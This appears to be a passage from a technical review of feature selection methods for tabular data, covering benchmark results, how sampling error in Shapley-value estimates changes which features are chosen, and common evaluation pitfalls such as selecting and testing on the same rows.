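*SelectArena* (Schäfer, Matus and colleagues, 2026) did include random selection. It compared 15 selectors on 71 real datasets with five prediction models, and proposed no selector of its own. None of the 15 uses Shapley values, so the benchmark cannot rank the methods above, but it shows how strong the simple alternatives are.

The four best selectors for prediction were random forest importance, mutual information, a single decision tree and the F-test. The F-test was also among the fastest, the most stable, and the best at rejecting added noise columns. It considers one feature at a time, so it cannot detect features that work only in combination. Its good results suggest that missing such combinations makes little difference on most real tables, which weakens one of the main arguments for evaluating coalitions.

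Methods that retrain on many subsets did badly, but each had only one hour. Backward elimination ran out of time in up to 47% of runs, and its selection was then completed at random. The result therefore reflects how long these methods take more than which features they would eventually choose.

### How sampling error changes the selected set

Suppose the model has room for one more feature. Age has a true Shapley value of 1.6 points and income has 1.2, and sampling gives each estimate a standard error of 0.3. If the estimates equal the true values, the 95% intervals are 1.0 to 2.2 for age and 0.6 to 1.8 for income, so they overlap.

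If the errors are independent, the difference between the two estimates has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.3^2}=0.42$. Income then gets the higher estimate in 17% of runs, and two separate runs keep different features 29% of the time. Sampling more orders lowers both percentages, and redundancy between the features raises them.

Selection can still vary between runs when the cut-off is fixed. With a cut-off of 1.0, income passes in 75% of runs, so two runs disagree about it 38% of the time.

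Two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. With independent errors, these two intervals would overlap at any difference below 1.18 points, but a difference of 0.83 points is already significant at the 5% level. It is therefore better to compute an interval for the difference itself.

Selection also makes the chosen features look better than they are. If ten features each have a true score of 1.0 and a standard error of 0.3, the highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.46. Sampling more orders reduces this bias but does not remove the error from having a limited number of rows. The intervals for population importance discussed earlier include both sources of error.

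Five runs of SVEA on the Heart dataset, each with different training rows, selected four different feature sets, although features 12 and 13 were in all of them. Tripathi and colleagues suspect that the sampling of feature orders caused the variation, but the change of rows could also be responsible.

### Weaknesses of the tests

**Selecting and testing on the same rows.** In a table with 100 rows and 1,000 useless columns, the best column typically has a correlation of about 0.3 with the target by chance. If the analyst selects it using all the rows and cross-validates afterwards, the correlation also appears in the test rows, so the column looks useful. Repeating the selection inside each training part avoids this. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) combines this nested cross-validation with selection on many resampled versions of the data.

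Verhaeghe and colleagues selected features on the training rows and then cross-validated on those same rows, so the cross-validation results are too optimistic. Their separate test set avoids this problem. On CT location, forward selection looked better in cross-validation than on the test set. They resampled the test rows 1,000 times to get error bars, but the error bars don't show how much accuracy would change if another training set led to a different selection.

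**Features selected with one model may not suit another.** On Thyroid, the linear version of SVEA selected feature 4, and a non-linear support vector machine using only that feature reached an accuracy of 0.78. When Tripathi and colleagues computed the scores with the non-linear model, SVEA selected feature 2 and accuracy was 0.91. On Gina, Powershap kept 105 features with CatBoost but 43 with XGBoost. One likely reason is that XGBoost tends to use only one of several identical columns, while CatBoost spreads the importance among them.

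The mismatch between selector and final model is not always harmful. In the benchmark by Schäfer and colleagues, features chosen by random forest importance worked best with TabICLv2, a pre-trained network, and matching the selector to the model brought no clear benefit. But features scored on a substitute that takes less computation should still be checked on the final model. *Evolutionary Router Feature Generation for Zero-Shot Graph Anomaly Detection with Mixture-of-Experts* (Jiang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) uses such a substitute, a small proxy task, to avoid training the full system for every feature set.

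If two selectors were equally good, one of them would still win on all five datasets about 6% of the time. Schäfer and colleagues reviewed 20 earlier benchmarks, and none had more than seven datasets that met their standards for real tabular data.

When features carry overlapping information, many different subsets predict equally well, so good accuracy does not show that a selector found the right features. *Robustness of Random Forest-based gene selection methods* (2013) therefore warns that the error rate after selection can be deceptive, and counts how many genes each method selects consistently. A stable selection can still be redundant. In ovarian cancer data, *RobustModelMaker* kept three versions of the same biomarker, CA-125, from different test panels.
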